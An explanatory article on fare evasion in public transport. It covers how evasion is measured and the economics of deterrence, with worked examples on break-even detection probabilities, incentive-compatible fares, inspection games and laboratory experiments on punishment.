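# Fare evasion and deterrence: when honest payment pays, and what experiments show about inspections, rewards and automated enforcement

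## How can passengers travel without paying, and how is evasion measured?

Fare evasion is using public transport without paying the fare the trip requires. It ranges from jumping a turnstile to riding two stops further than a ticket allows, and it occurs wherever operators charge. Economists, criminologists and transport engineers have studied it since at least 1980. Operators lose money to evasion, which is also a convenient example of how people behave when they can use a service first and are only sometimes checked for payment. Television licence fees, taxes and electricity bills work in a somewhat similar way.

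An operator can change the chance of a check, the size of the fine, the visibility of its inspectors or the reward for paying. Whether any of these changes reduces evasion depends on how the operator collects fares, and testing them requires a way to count the passengers who do not pay.

### Four ways to collect a fare

*Fare evasion in public transport systems* (Barabino, Lai and Olivo, 2020), a review of 113 studies, sorts ticketing systems by where passengers pay and whether the operator checks every payment or only some. Gates check every ticket before passengers reach the platform. On many buses, the driver checks every passenger at the front door, taking money or looking at passes. Conductors, now less common, sell and inspect tickets during the ride. The fourth system, proof of payment, has no barrier at entry, but passengers must show a valid ticket if an inspector asks.

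All four methods of fare collection can be evaded. *Measuring and Managing Fare Evasion*, a National Academies study of North American practice, lists the usual techniques at gates: following closely behind a paying passenger, crawling under the turnstile, and leaving by the emergency exit so that a friend can come in. On buses, people board by the rear door or pay less than the full fare. On trains with conductors, passengers may escape paying because the conductor can't get through a crowded carriage. Under proof of payment, the evader simply boards. Forgery plays a small part. In a San Francisco survey cited in the study, 41% of evasion involved no proof of payment, 26% an invalid transfer or receipt, and 1% a counterfeit.

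Toronto runs three of these systems. Its auditor general measured the share of passengers who did not pay in 2018, and CAAF, a Canadian foundation for public-sector auditing, gives the results: 15.2% on streetcars, which use proof of payment and open all their doors; 5.1% on buses, where most passengers walk past the driver; and 3.7% on the gated subway. This order is what one would expect, but streetcar and subway passengers may differ in other ways, so the gates may not explain the whole gap between them.

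Operators choose proof of payment, the arrangement most open to evasion, mostly to save on staff. Barabino and colleagues trace the growth of evasion to the 1960s, when European operators began to give up conductors, with American ones following soon after. Proof of payment also lets passengers board through every door, which shortens stops, and it frees drivers from handling cash. Sometimes operators have little choice, because a tram stop on a pavement has no wall to put a gate in. The Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, reports in its *Independent review of TOCs' revenue protection practices* (2025) that most stations on Britain's main lines have no ticket gates. It adds that gates are expensive and that train operating companies (TOCs) must still staff them.

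### One unpaid ride, and many

Economists call a good excludable if its supplier can keep out people who do not pay. A gated subway is largely excludable, but a proof-of-payment tram is much less so. This allows free riding, which means using a service that others pay for without paying one's own share. *Fare Evasion and its Impact on Measured Ridership* (Monson, 2025), a literature review for California's transport department, treats fare evasion as an example of this free-rider problem.

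In a hypothetical example, a bus trip costs $120 to run and 40 passengers pay $3 each, so fares exactly cover the cost. If one passenger stops paying, the operator loses $3, but fuel use barely changes, the driver earns the same wage, and nobody on board notices. Not paying seems reasonable to that passenger, because the bus will run tomorrow with or without the $3. But the other 39 can reason the same way. If they all do, revenue falls to zero while the trip still costs $120, and somebody else has to pay for the bus or it stops running.

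The example also shows how multiplying unpaid trips by the full fare can overstate lost revenue. If the free rider would have walked had the driver insisted on payment, the unpaid ride cost the operator almost nothing.

### Deterrence, and how to test it

An operator that cannot keep evaders out can threaten them with a penalty. Criminologists describe the threat by its certainty (how likely the penalty is), its severity (how large it is) and its swiftness (how soon it follows the offence). A $1,000 fine that almost no evader receives is severe but uncertain, while a $10 charge taken automatically from every evader's bank account the same evening is mild, certain and swift.

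General deterrence is the effect of a threatened penalty on everyone, including passengers who buy a ticket because they have heard about the charge for travelling without one. If a passenger buys a ticket because they were charged last month, that is specific deterrence, the effect of an actual penalty on the person who received it. Swiss operators rely on both. *Visible or Covert?* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026), a study of bus inspections, reports that Swiss operators charge a passenger without a valid ticket CHF 100 the first time, CHF 140 the second and CHF 170 the third.

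A fall in evasion after a crackdown, meaning many checks in a short period or a small area, is weak evidence by itself that the crackdown worked, because the weather, the school holidays or a fare change may have caused it. Researchers have three main ways to address this problem. In a field experiment, they assign the change at random in the real service, for instance by drawing lots to decide which 50 of 100 bus lines get twice as many inspections. In a lab-in-the-field experiment, they give the service's real users a laboratory task, such as a game for money in which players decide whether to buy a ticket. This gives researchers tight control, but people may behave differently in a game than on the way to work. In a quasi-experiment, they use variation that they did not assign. Wallimann and colleagues, for example, compared 178,686 inspection records from uniformed and plain-clothes inspectors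 at PostAuto, the largest Swiss regional bus operator. PostAuto had decided what the inspectors wore, so the researchers had to assume that the choice of clothing was as good as random after they allowed for measurable differences between lines.

### Who counts as an evader?

All three methods need a count of evaders, but operators do not agree on what an evader is. Barabino and colleagues found no commonly accepted definition in the literature and proposed one that requires the passenger to have *deliberately* failed to buy, validate or correctly use a ticket. Inspectors cannot see intent, so they record anyone without a valid fare, whether by mistake or fraud.

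The standard hard case in defining evasion is a commuter who has paid for the month but leaves the card at home or forgets to tap it on the reader. The operator loses no money, but Washington State law treats failure to show a validated card as evasion. The board of Denver's transit agency, by contrast, forbids inspectors to cite anyone who holds a valid pass. The National Academies explain that the stricter rule exists because agencies around Seattle use the taps to divide revenue among themselves. Monson notes that an unchecked monthly pass also leaves the same gap in ridership statistics as an evaded fare.

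In Switzerland, a ticket bought on a smartphone seconds after the train starts moving is invalid, and the industry has refused to allow a grace period, according to Le News' *SwissPass says no to ticket-buying grace period* (2026). Brunner (2026), in *Face à ces amendes polémiques, Berne a retourné sa veste*, reported that the federal transport office now supports fines for such tickets, which it sharply criticised three years ago. Discount cards cause similar disputes in Britain, where the Office of Rail and Road describes a woman who used hers before 10 a.m. on a ticket too cheap to qualify at that hour. The error saved her £1.60, and she was convicted and fined more than £450.

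Asking passengers about their motives helps only a little in estimating how many evade fares deliberately. When Sound Transit, a Seattle-area operator, asked people why they had no proof of payment, 22% said that they had forgotten to tap and 14% that they had tapped but the card had not worked. Only 1% said that they could have paid but had decided to take a chance. The true share who took a chance is probably higher, because passengers caught without a ticket have good reason to give an innocent answer, but the survey cannot show how much higher.

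### How a recorded rate goes wrong

The evasion rate can mean the share of all trips made without a valid fare, or the share of checked passengers who don't have one. Operators usually want the first figure, but their data usually comes from checks. In an earlier survey cited by the National Academies, 65% of agencies relied on counts from ordinary inspections.

Managers send inspectors where they expect to find evaders rather than at random, which pushes the recorded rate up. Suppose two equally busy lines have true evasion rates of 4% and 16%, for an average of 10%. If inspectors make 90% of their checks on the worse line, they will record a rate of 14.8%.

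Other errors lower the measured evasion rate. Some passengers, whom Sound Transit's staff call "hoppers", get off when they see inspectors get on. Inspectors let some offenders go with a warning, and eight of 28 agencies in one survey kept no record of warnings. Inspectors can also overestimate how many people they check. When Toronto's auditors observed inspections, some of the inspectors' estimates of tickets inspected were twice the auditors' own.

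The table below shows how these errors compound, using an invented example of 1,000 passengers, 100 of whom have no valid ticket. Each row adds one error to those in the row above.

| What happens | Evaders recorded | Passengers recorded as checked | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors check everyone and log every case | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 60 evaders get off when they see the inspectors | 40 | 940 | 4.3% |
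| Inspectors give 20 of the rest a warning and do not log it | 20 | 940 | 2.1% |
| Inspectors overestimate the number checked by a factor of two | 20 | 1,880 | 1.1% |

True evasion is 10% throughout, provided the 60 passengers who got off also ride the next tram without paying. Yet a manager who sent inspectors out in plain clothes one year and in uniform the next could report that evasion had more than halved.

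A real example comes from Minneapolis, where researchers in 2014 calculated the evasion rate on one light rail line from two sets of police data. The rate was 4.4% to 5.5% of fares checked according to officers' handheld card readers, but 0.55% to 0.7% according to their written activity logs. The readers covered only smart cards, so the two groups of passengers were not identical. The researchers also suggested that discretion played a part, since an officer may let a passenger off when the reader flags a transfer that expired five minutes ago. Officers also recorded the number of people checked from memory. Separate surveys of a statistical sample estimated evasion at 3.4% to 4.7% that year, close to the readers' figure, and at 8.3% to 10.4% two years later.

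The National Academies prefer surveys of this sort. Staff, preferably in plain clothes, check a random selection of vehicles and record every case of evasion, whether or not they issue a fine. TTC's *2023 Fare Evasion Study Overview* (2024) describes a survey by Toronto's transit agency in which plainclothes inspectors made 25,730 observations between April and October. Surveys are expensive and can miss some evasion. Toronto's auditors had been unable to check tickets in the rush hour because the vehicles were too full, and suspected that evasion was higher then for the same reason.

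Operators can also estimate evasion by comparing the number of people their door sensors count with the number of fares their readers register. The sensors work all day on every vehicle that has them, but the gap includes passengers who did not scan a valid pass as well as those who did not pay.

Estimates of fare evasion can differ widely because there are so many ways to measure it. BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, estimates that about 5% of its riders evade fares, while a civil grand jury suggested 15%, which BART disputes.

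### The scale in two countries

Switzerland keeps unusually good records of the people it catches. Since 2019 all operators have entered them in a single national register, which shows whom to charge the higher amounts. Wallimann and colleagues report that the register recorded 1,173,295 passengers without a valid or fully valid ticket in 2025. Alliance SwissPass, the operators' association, estimated the revenue lost in 2024 at up to CHF 200 million and expected little change for 2025. A loss of CHF 200 million would be about 2.8% of that year's total revenue of CHF 7.04 billion.

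Le News' *The rapid rise of fare dodging in Switzerland* (2025) reports that the number of fare evaders caught has risen every year since the register began and had more than doubled by 2024. This does not show that the Swiss have become less honest. In Bluewin's *Swiss public transport companies are catching more and more fare dodgers* (2026), the association's spokesperson attributed the latest increase to more passengers and to more frequent and efficient inspections. The association assumes that the share travelling without a ticket has hardly changed, but this cannot be tested with the register. Le News' *Continued rise in number of fare evaders caught on Swiss public transport* (2026) points out that Switzerland publishes no single national count of journeys, but calculating an evasion rate would require the number of passengers inspectors checked instead.

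A rough calculation suggests that the register misses most unpaid trips. If the average unpaid fare were CHF 5, a figure chosen only for illustration, a loss of CHF 200 million would mean 40 million unpaid trips, and the 1.17 million recorded cases would be about 3% of them.

Great Britain has a larger railway but no comparable record. Passengers made around 1.6 billion journeys on its main lines in 2023–24. The industry and the transport department estimate that evasion and ticket fraud cost at least £350 million to £400 million a year, or about 25 pence a journey, and some in the industry told the Office of Rail and Road that they believe the true figure is higher. The regulator found no consistent measures across the train companies, which use different names for similar actions. It also found no published data on what the companies do to passengers without tickets or whether this reduces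 the loss. In March 2026 the UK government acknowledged in its response to the regulator, *ORR independent review of train operator revenue protection practices* (2026), that operators still collect their data in different ways. It expects a shared system for the companies under government contract to be ready in 2027.

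## How likely must detection be before paying is cheaper than evading?

A passenwho buys a ticket pays a small, certain amount, while one who evades usually pays nothing but occasionally pays much more. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay from 1968, set out the method economists still use to compare such choices. He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money in another way, and he meant this to cover everything from murder to tax evasion and traffic offences. For a tram ride, the comparison requires the fare, the penalty and the chance of being caught.

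### The break-even probability

Let *t* be the fare, *F* the total penalty, including any fare the inspector collects on the spot, and *p* the probability that an inspector checks the passenger during the trip. Paying costs *t*, and evading costs *pF* on average. A risk-neutral passenger, meaning one who cares only about the average cost, pays when *pF* is greater than *t*. This happens when *p* is above *t*/*F*, the break-even detection probability.

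With a fare of €2 and a penalty of €80, the break-even probability of being caught is 2/80, or 2.5%, which is one check in 40 trips. Over those 40 trips, an honest passenger spends €80 on fares and an evader pays one €80 penalty on average. If inspectors check only one trip in 50, the evader saves €100 in fares for each €80 penalty. A €60 monthly pass used for 40 trips costs €1.50 a trip, which lowers the break-even probability to 1.9%.

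Most people, however, dislike a small chance of a large loss more than a certain small loss with the same average cost. Economists call this risk aversion, and they model it by letting each lost euro hurt more the fewer euros a person has left. If *U*(*W*) is the value a passenger puts on having *W* euros, the break-even probability becomes

*p* = [*U*(*W*) − *U*(*W* − *t*)] / [*U*(*W*) − *U*(*W* − *F*)]

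This equals *t*/*F* again when *U* is linear. When *U* is concave, like a logarithm, the passenger starts paying at a lower probability of detection, and the reduction is largest for people with little money.

Becker used the same reasoning to interpret a common belief among judges, that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. Doubling the probability of detection, *p*, has the same effect as doubling the fine, *F*, on a risk-neutral person, but a smaller effect on a risk-averse one. Becker concluded that if offenders respond more to *p*, they must enjoy risk. But they could also respond more to *p* for other reasons. A passenger may see inspectors every week without knowing the size of the fine, and raising the fine from €80 to €160 may not deter someone who cannot pay either amount.

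Passengers also have to guess *p*. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out that only the perceived probability affects behaviour, so hiring more inspectors may take some time to have any effect. An operator could also try to raise the perceived probability without raising the real one. Boyd (2020), in *Revisiting the foundations of fare evasion research*, even suggests ways to deceive passengers about the risk of being caught.

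Escalating fines make the break-even probability depend on a passenger's record. Suppose the fine is €80 the first time and €120 the second, and inspectors check 2% of trips. A new evader expects to lose €1.60 a trip, so he doesn't pay if the fare is higher than that. Once he has been caught, which takes 50 trips on average, evading costs him an expected €2.40 a trip, and he buys tickets if the fare is lower. But the record may lapse. *Payment Evasion* (Buehler, Halbheer and Lechner, 2015) reports that in Zurich the higher fines applied only to offences within two years of the last one, and that privacy law required the operator to delete the records of people who had not reoffended by then.

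A fine deters only people who expect to pay it. If a passenger expects to pay a share *c* of the penalties she receives, the break-even probability rises to *t*/(*cF*), and when *c* is zero no inspection rate is high enough. Barabino and colleagues cite research from New South Wales in which homeless people, the mentally ill and people just out of prison were more likely than others to receive fines and were unable to pay them. They also describe a controlled experiment on Dutch railways by the criminologist Catrien Bijleveld, in which ordinary civil debt collection worked better for recovering fines than passing the case to the justice ministry's fine collection agency.

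The table applies each complication separately to the €2 fare.

| Passenger | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, €80 penalty | 2.5% |
| Risk-averse (logarithmic *U*), €1,000 in hand | 2.4% |
| Risk-averse (logarithmic *U*), €200 in hand | 2.0% |
| Believes checks are twice as common as they are | 1.25% |
| Already has one offence, so faces a €120 penalty | 1.7% |
| Expects to pay only half of all penalties | 5.0% |

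### Why not fine heavily and check rarely?

A risk-neutral passenger considers only the expected fine, *pF*, so an operator can cut checks and raise the fine in proportion without making evasion any cheaper. An operator that checks 2.5% of trips with 100 inspectors and charges €80 could instead keep one inspector and charge €8,000. Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. Becker therefore concluded that, if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least when *p* is close to zero and the fine is very high. Polinsky and Shavell add that even then some under-deterrence is worthwhile. The last few people deterred would have gained about as much from the offence as others would have lost, so checks to stop them are a poor use of money.

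Becker himself noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, which makes each conviction more expensive. An inspector who would fine a teenager €80 might well let the same teenager go if the fine were €8,000. Becker also acknowledged that society might dislike a large gap between the few offenders who are punished and the many who escape.

Becker thought risk aversion strengthened the case for rare, heavy fines, because a larger *F* deters risk-averse people more even when *pF* stays the same. Polinsky and Shavell disagreed because they counted the welfare of people who still offend, for whom the risk of a ruinous fine is itself a cost. For the operator, this cost shows up as lost revenue. If it raises the fine tenfold, it can cut checks by more than 90% and keep deterrence constant, so it collects less in fines, and the shortfall may exceed the wages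 it saves. A reader who gives no weight to an evader's fear can set aside part of this objection, but that is harder to do for passengers who left their pass at home and face the same €8,000 fine.

A more practical problem is that passengers can't pay more than they own. If a passenger owns €500, a fine of €8,000 is in effect a fine of €500, and at a detection probability of 0.025% his expected fine for evading a €2 fare is 12.5 cents. Under the old combination of an €80 fine and a 2.5% detection probability, it would have been €2, the break-even point. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, found that when wealth varies, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest people and may be below that of most people.

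If inspectors mistakenly let off a share *a* of the evaders they check and wrongly fine a share *w* of the paying passengers they check, evading costs *p*(1 − *a*)*F* on average and paying costs *t* + *pwF*. Paying is cheaper only when *p*(1 − *a* − *w*)*F* is greater than *t*. If inspectors let off 10% of evaders and wrongly fine 2% of payers, the break-even probability in the €2 example rises from 2.5% to 2.8%. At equal rates, both errors weaken deterrence to the same degree, but wrongful fines also give honest people a reason to stop using the service. A risk-averse passenger will mind a wrongful fine far more at €8,000 than at €80.

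Many people think a penalty should match the gravity of the offence, and Polinsky and Shavell accept that a very high fine for a minor offence is then no longer the best policy. A lower fine may require more checks to maintain deterrence, or it may justify fewer because each check deters less. A uniform maximum fine also lacks what economists call marginal deterrence, an incentive for people who have decided to cheat to choose a smaller offence. For example, riding one stop too far would carry the same fine as forging an annual pass.

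### When passengers differ

If all passengers were the same, everyone would evade at a detection probability of 2.4% and nobody would at 2.6%. Real evasion rates lie between these extremes because passengers differ. Colin Boyd and three co-authors included such differences in an early model of fare evasion, published in 1989.

Some passengers will pay and others evade at the same fare and penalty if they differ in their beliefs about *p*, the chance of being caught. Imagine 1,000 passengers whose guesses are spread evenly between zero and 5%. With a €2 fare and an €80 penalty, the 500 who guess below 2.5% evade. Raising the penalty to €100 lowers the threshold to 2%, and 400 evade. At €160, 250 still do. Each extra euro deters fewer people than the last, and no fine deters a passenger who is sure there are no inspectors. Boyd has since objected that later models include the effect of inspections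 on evasion but leave out the effect of evasion on inspections, which occurs because an inspector who is writing out a penalty can't check anyone else.

Passengers may also differ in how much they value a proper, worry-free ride, and Buehler and colleagues base their pricing model on this difference. In the model, a company sets the ticket price and a fine, which is capped by law, and keeps the money from both. People can buy a ticket, evade or stay away. Evading feels like a worse version of the same product, so those who value the ride most buy a ticket, those who value it least stay away, and the evaders fall in between.

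Suppose the value of a paid ride is spread evenly between €0 and €10 across the population, an evaded ride is worth 60% as much to each person, and an evader expects to lose €1 in fines. Ignoring running costs, the company earns most by deliberately setting the fare above the expected fine, at €3. Half the population then buys a ticket, a third evades, and a sixth stays away. If the fines went to someone else, the best fare would be €2.50. The company charges more when it keeps the fines because some customers who stop buying at the higher fare evade instead, and it still collects an average of €1 from each of them.

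This also means that a higher legal maximum fine does not necessarily reduce evasion, since the company may respond by raising the ticket price. In the example, doubling the expected fine to €2 raises the best price to €4 but still halves the share who evade. In other versions of the model, the price increase can cancel the reduction in evasion.

This model may not describe public transport well, because many operators are public bodies that do not set fares to maximise profit. Buehler and colleagues found that even the cheapest Zurich ticket cost more than the expected fine, as their model predicts, but this would also be true if the operator simply did not want to pay for more inspectors.

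### Fares that survive random checks

The break-even formula also gives the highest fare an operator can charge before evading becomes cheaper than paying. With a fine *F* and an inspection rate *p*, that fare is *t* = *pF*. Bó and Ko (2026), in *Incentive-Compatible Pricing of Public Transportation*, extend this from one trip to a whole network. They call a set of fares incentive-compatible if no passenger can save money by doing anything other than buying the right ticket.

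That condition is stricter than it looks, because passengers can pay for part of a trip. In March 2026, a single ticket in Berlin cost €4.00, and a short-trip ticket, valid for three underground stops, cost €2.80. Someone going four stops could buy the short-trip ticket and risk the last stop to save €1.20. With an €80 penalty, this would save money on average if the chance of being checked on that stop was below 1.5%. A passenger one stop beyond her ticket usually faces the same penalty as one with no ticket.

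Bó and Ko's solution is to price each stretch of line separately. The most the operator can charge for a stretch is the fine multiplied by the expected number of checks per passenger, which is the number of checks inspectors make there divided by the number of passengers passing through. The fare for a trip is the sum of these amounts over its stretches. A passenger who leaves some stretches unpaid then saves exactly as much as she expects to lose in fines, so no combination of tickets and evasion is cheaper than the full ticket. If the operator charged more for any trip, riding without a ticket would be cheaper.

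Route choice complicates the calculation because fares and routes depend on each other. When more people use a stretch, each is less likely to be checked, so the highest workable fare falls, which attracts still more people. Bó and Ko prove that a consistent set of fares and routes exists. They find it by sending everyone along the shortest route, computing fares, moving anyone who would prefer another route, and repeating until nobody moves.

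They then apply the model to the Washington Metro and ask what would happen if random checks replaced its gates. They combine ridership from 2012, about 724,000 trips a day, with fares from 2019, which ran from $2 to $6. They assume 30 inspectors, the same number per passenger as in Berlin. They set the fine so that incentive-compatible fares would raise as much as the gated system does. It ranges from $61 in the evening to $222 in the afternoon peak.

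One of their examples is a morning trip from Huntington, at the southern end of the Yellow Line, to L'Enfant Plaza in the centre. The fare is $3.80, which is cheaper than riding without a ticket, because the expected fines for the whole trip are $4.67. But a ticket as far as the Pentagon costs $3.25, and the last stretch is so busy that the expected fine on it is only 22 cents. Paying for only the first seven of the eight stretches therefore saves the passenger 33 cents compared with the full fare.

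The table shows the result for the whole network, first with inspectors spread evenly and then with more of them on busier stretches.

| | Inspectors spread evenly | Inspectors in proportion to passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with no ticket, 2019 fares | 68% | 51% |
| Trips with a partial ticket, 2019 fares | 4% | 22% |
| Revenue lost, 2019 fares | 62% | 51% |
| Revenue lost after adjusting fares | 21% | 15% |

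The adjustment in the last row only lowers fares. Fully incentive-compatible fares would range from 12 cents for a short, busy trip to more than $18 for a long one through quiet suburbs, so Bó and Ko cap them at the 2019 level. They then cut any fare that passengers could still beat by buying a ticket for part of the trip and risking a fine on the rest. With inspectors spread evenly, these cuts roughly double daily revenue, from $0.90 million with fares unchanged to $1.86 million.

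The size of these losses depends heavily on the assumptions. Washington's maximum civil penalty has been $50 since 2019. At that level, the highest workable fares in the afternoon peak would be less than a quarter of those in the model, and the losses would be larger. But Bó and Ko also assume that every passenger knows the odds and evades to save a few cents, which raises their estimates. In their model, if passengers evade only when it saves them at least $3 on tickets, the loss at 2019 fares with evenly spread inspectors drops from 62% to 29%. With a $5 threshold, it drops to 8%.

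### Paying when evasion is cheaper

Zurich's records suggest that most passengers pay even when evading would save them a little money. Between 2009 and 2013, inspectors there checked about 1.3% of passengers. The cheapest ticket cost CHF 2.20, while the expected penalty for riding without one ranged from CHF 1.10 for a first offence to CHF 2.15 for a third or later one, so evading was cheaper on average even for repeat offenders. Yet Buehler and colleagues estimated from the passengers checked that only 1.5% were evading. Some evaders surely got off when they saw inspectors coming, but even if the true rate was five times higher, more than nine passengers in ten were paying.

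Risk aversion alone can hardly explain this. Under the logarithmic formula used above, a passenger facing the first-offence penalty of CHF 80 would be better off buying a ticket only if she had no more than CHF 100 left. It is more plausible that passengers overestimated their chance of being checked, since a passenger who thought checks were twice as common as they were would have paid. Passes, which make each trip cheaper, and a dislike of cheating or public embarrassment are also more plausible explanations. Buehler and colleagues account for this dislike with an evasion cost that covers moral discomfort and inconvenience. In Zurich, an evasion cost of CHF 1.10 a trip would have been enough to make a first-time evader pay. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

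Other people evade when paying would be much cheaper. The British passenger who used her discount card too early faced a fine so large that even a 0.4% chance of detection should have deterred her, but she had made a mistake about the rules and was not weighing the odds. Habit may matter too. Some passengers in Zurich received eight or more penalties within a year, which cost them at least CHF 1,100 at the rates then in force. People who ride that often would probably have saved money with a pass. *An empirical model for the psychology of deliberate and unintentional fare evasion* (Currie and Delbosc, 2017) treats deliberate and accidental evasion as separate problems in Melbourne, where evasion cost about A$55 million a year. Their later review, *Why do people fare evade?* (2019), describes a wider shift in research from inspection rates towards passengers' motives.

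## What happens when the operator also chooses how often to check?

The break-even formula treats the chance of a check as fixed. In practice, an operator can send out more inspectors when evasion rises and fewer when it falls, and passengers can adjust in turn. Game theorists call this an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to comply and the other chooses whether to check.

### A game with no stable pair of choices

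In this example, the fare is still €2 and the penalty €80, checking one passenger costs the operator €1 in wages, and the operator keeps the penalty. *Optimal Choices of Fare Collection Systems for Public Transportations* (Sasaki, 2013) uses this kind of game to compare gates with proof of payment. Each cell of the table gives the passenger's gain or loss first and the operator's second.

| | Operator checks | Operator does not check |
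|---|---|---|
| Passenger pays | −€2, €1 | −€2, €2 |
| Passenger evades | −€80, €79 | €0, €0 |

In every cell, one side would do better by changing its choice. If the passenger pays and the operator checks, the operator can save €1 by not checking. Once it stops, the passenger can save €2 by evading. Once she evades, the operator can earn €79 by checking. She would then rather pay €2 than €80, which returns them to the first cell.

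The way out is for both sides to be unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. A pair of such plans is stable only if each leaves the other side with nothing to gain by switching, since otherwise that side would always take the better action and the cycle would begin again. Let *e* be the probability that the passenger evades and *k* the cost of a check. A check brings in the penalty *F* with probability *e*, so the operator is indifferent between checking and not checking when *eF* = *k*, or

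*e* = *k*/*F* = 1/80 = 1.25%

The passenger is indifferent between paying and evading at the break-even detection probability, *p* = *t*/*F* = 2.5%. In equilibrium, inspectors check 2.5% of passengers and 1.25% of trips go unpaid. The result is the same whether every passenger evades one trip in 80 or one passenger in 80 evades every time.

The evasion rate depends on the operator's costs, and the inspection rate depends on the passenger's. Doubling the penalty to €160 halves both rates. Doubling the fare to €4 leaves evasion at 1.25% of trips and doubles the inspection rate to 5%. Sasaki also gives passengers a moral cost of evading, *m*, which lowers the equilibrium inspection rate to (*t* − *m*)/*F*. If *m* is 50 cents, inspectors check 1.9% of passengers, but evasion stays at 1.25% because the operator checks less when passengers are more honest. Evasion disappears only when *m* is at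 least as large as the fare.

The fines in this equilibrium exactly cover the cost of the checks, so the operator's only loss is the 1.25% of fares that go unpaid, or 2.5 cents a passenger. Gates that cost more than that per passenger are not worth installing. Sasaki uses this to explain why proof of payment is rare in Japan, where the law keeps the penalty below three times the fare. With a €2 fare and a €6 penalty, one passenger in six would evade, inspectors would check one in three, and the loss would be 33 cents a passenger. The comparison overstates the benefit of gates, because Sasaki assumes that nobody gets past them without paying.

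### When the fine goes to someone else

Sasaki notes that in some cities the courts or another body collect the fines. The people who decide whether to check may then care about catching evaders but not about the size of the penalty. Suppose a catch is worth a fixed €10 to an inspector, as a bonus or as credit with her manager, and each check takes effort she values at €1. She is indifferent between checking and not checking when 10*e* = 1, so equilibrium evasion is 10%. Raising the penalty from €80 to €160 leaves evasion at 10%, because the inspector's payoff doesn't depend on the penalty. The passenger's does, so the equilibrium rate of checking halves from 2.5% to 1.25%.

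The political scientist George Tsebelis used this logic around 1990 to argue that penalties do not affect crime. In his account, a higher fine first persuades some passengers to pay. Inspectors then catch fewer evaders, so checking is no longer worth the effort and they do less of it. Passengers notice and go back to evading, until one in ten does and a check is again just worth its €1 cost.

This argument could explain why studies of harsher sentences often find little effect on crime. But the result would be the same if offenders didn't know the sentence or didn't expect to be caught.

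The conclusion also depends heavily on what the inspector earns. If the reward rises with the fine, as it does for an operator that keeps the money, a higher fine reduces evasion. The conclusion also fails when the fine is less than the fare. With a €2 fare and a €1 fine, everyone would evade even if inspectors checked every passenger, so raising the fine to €80 would greatly reduce evasion.

Another objection is that inspectors may not be able to check less often when the fine rises. Many operators set the number of inspectors in an annual budget, and a team on an eight-hour shift checks about as many people after the increase as before. If the inspection rate stays at 2%, raising the penalty from €80 to €120 raises the expected penalty from €1.60 to €2.40. That is more than the €2 fare, so in the simple model everyone starts paying. Tsebelis's result therefore fits the long run better than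 the first months after a change.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, question whether people can reason as the equilibrium requires. Each side has to know what the other stands to gain, and then evade or inspect at exactly the rate that makes the other indifferent. But an indifferent passenger has no particular reason to evade one trip in ten rather than one in five.

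### Thieves and inspectors in Leipzig

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested Tsebelis's claim in a laboratory experiment with 196 students at the University of Leipzig. The students first earned money in a knowledge quiz. The computer then made half of them inspectors and the other half potential thieves, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round it formed new anonymous groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, in which case the victim lost 10 points and the thief gained 5. Each inspector was assigned one potential thief and could spend 5 points to find out whether that person had stolen, receiving 10 points if so. Rauhut and Junker describe the experiment in detail.

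The penalty for being caught stealing was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Half the sessions began with the low penalty and half with the high one, so that the effects of practice or boredom would not be mistaken for an effect of punishment. Theory predicts that theft should stay at 5/10 (50%) under both penalties, while checking should fall from 5/6 (83%) with the lower penalty to 5/25 (20%) with the higher one.

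In slides for a 2006 conference in Venice, Rauhut estimated that the high penalty reduced theft by about 21 percentage points and checking by about 15. The theory predicted no change in theft and a 63-point drop in checking. Inspectors checked less when the penalty rose, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but the drop was less than a quarter of the predicted size, and the penalty also deterred theft.

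The thieves' response made sense given how often the inspectors checked. Under the high penalty, inspectors checked more than 20% of the time, so stealing lost money on average. Under the low penalty, they checked less than 83% of the time, so stealing paid. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who misjudged the other side's behaviour or made partly random decisions, and concluded that real people do both. They argue that punishment deters because inspectors are not strategic enough to cancel its effect.

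Slow learning may account for part of the result. Rauhut compared the participants with a standard learning model, in which players respond to the other side's past choices, and found that they learned slowly. Fifteen rounds at each penalty may not have been enough to reach equilibrium, whereas commuters and inspectors have years to adjust. The participants were also stealing from another student, which some people will find harder than not paying a tram company. The experiment is good evidence against the strict claim that penalties never matter, but its 21 points cannot be applied to a tram network. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports later experiments on the effects of changing inspectors' rewards.

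### Announcing the inspection rate first

So far, the operator and passengers have chosen at the same time. If the operator instead commits to an inspection plan before passengers choose, it becomes the leader in a Stackelberg game. If it publishes an inspection rate of 2.6% and passengers believe it, evading a €2 fare costs €2.08 on average, so everyone in the model buys a ticket. The rate has to be slightly above 2.5%, because at exactly 2.5% passengers would be indifferent between paying and evading.

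| | Evasion, €80 penalty | Evasion, €160 penalty | Checks, €80 penalty | Checks, €160 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps the fine | 1.25% | 0.63% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Inspector earns €10 a catch | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Operator commits in advance | 0% | 0% | just above 2.5% | just above 1.25% |

An operator that keeps the fines gains no money by committing to a published inspection rate. Without commitment, it earns €1.975 a passenger, because fines cover the cost of the checks but 1.25% of fares go unpaid. With a published rate of 2.6%, it collects every fare but has no fines to cover the checks, so it earns €1.974. Commitment is worth far more where inspectors work for a fixed reward, because evasion falls from 10% to zero with hardly any extra checking, and fare income rises from €1.80 to €2 a passenger.

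An operator will find it hard to keep checking as often as it promised. Once everyone pays, each check costs €1 and catches nobody, so a manager who is short of money will want to stop the checks. Passengers who expect this will ignore the announcement. An operator might make its promise more credible by signing a long contract for inspectors' hours, or by publishing the number of checks every month.

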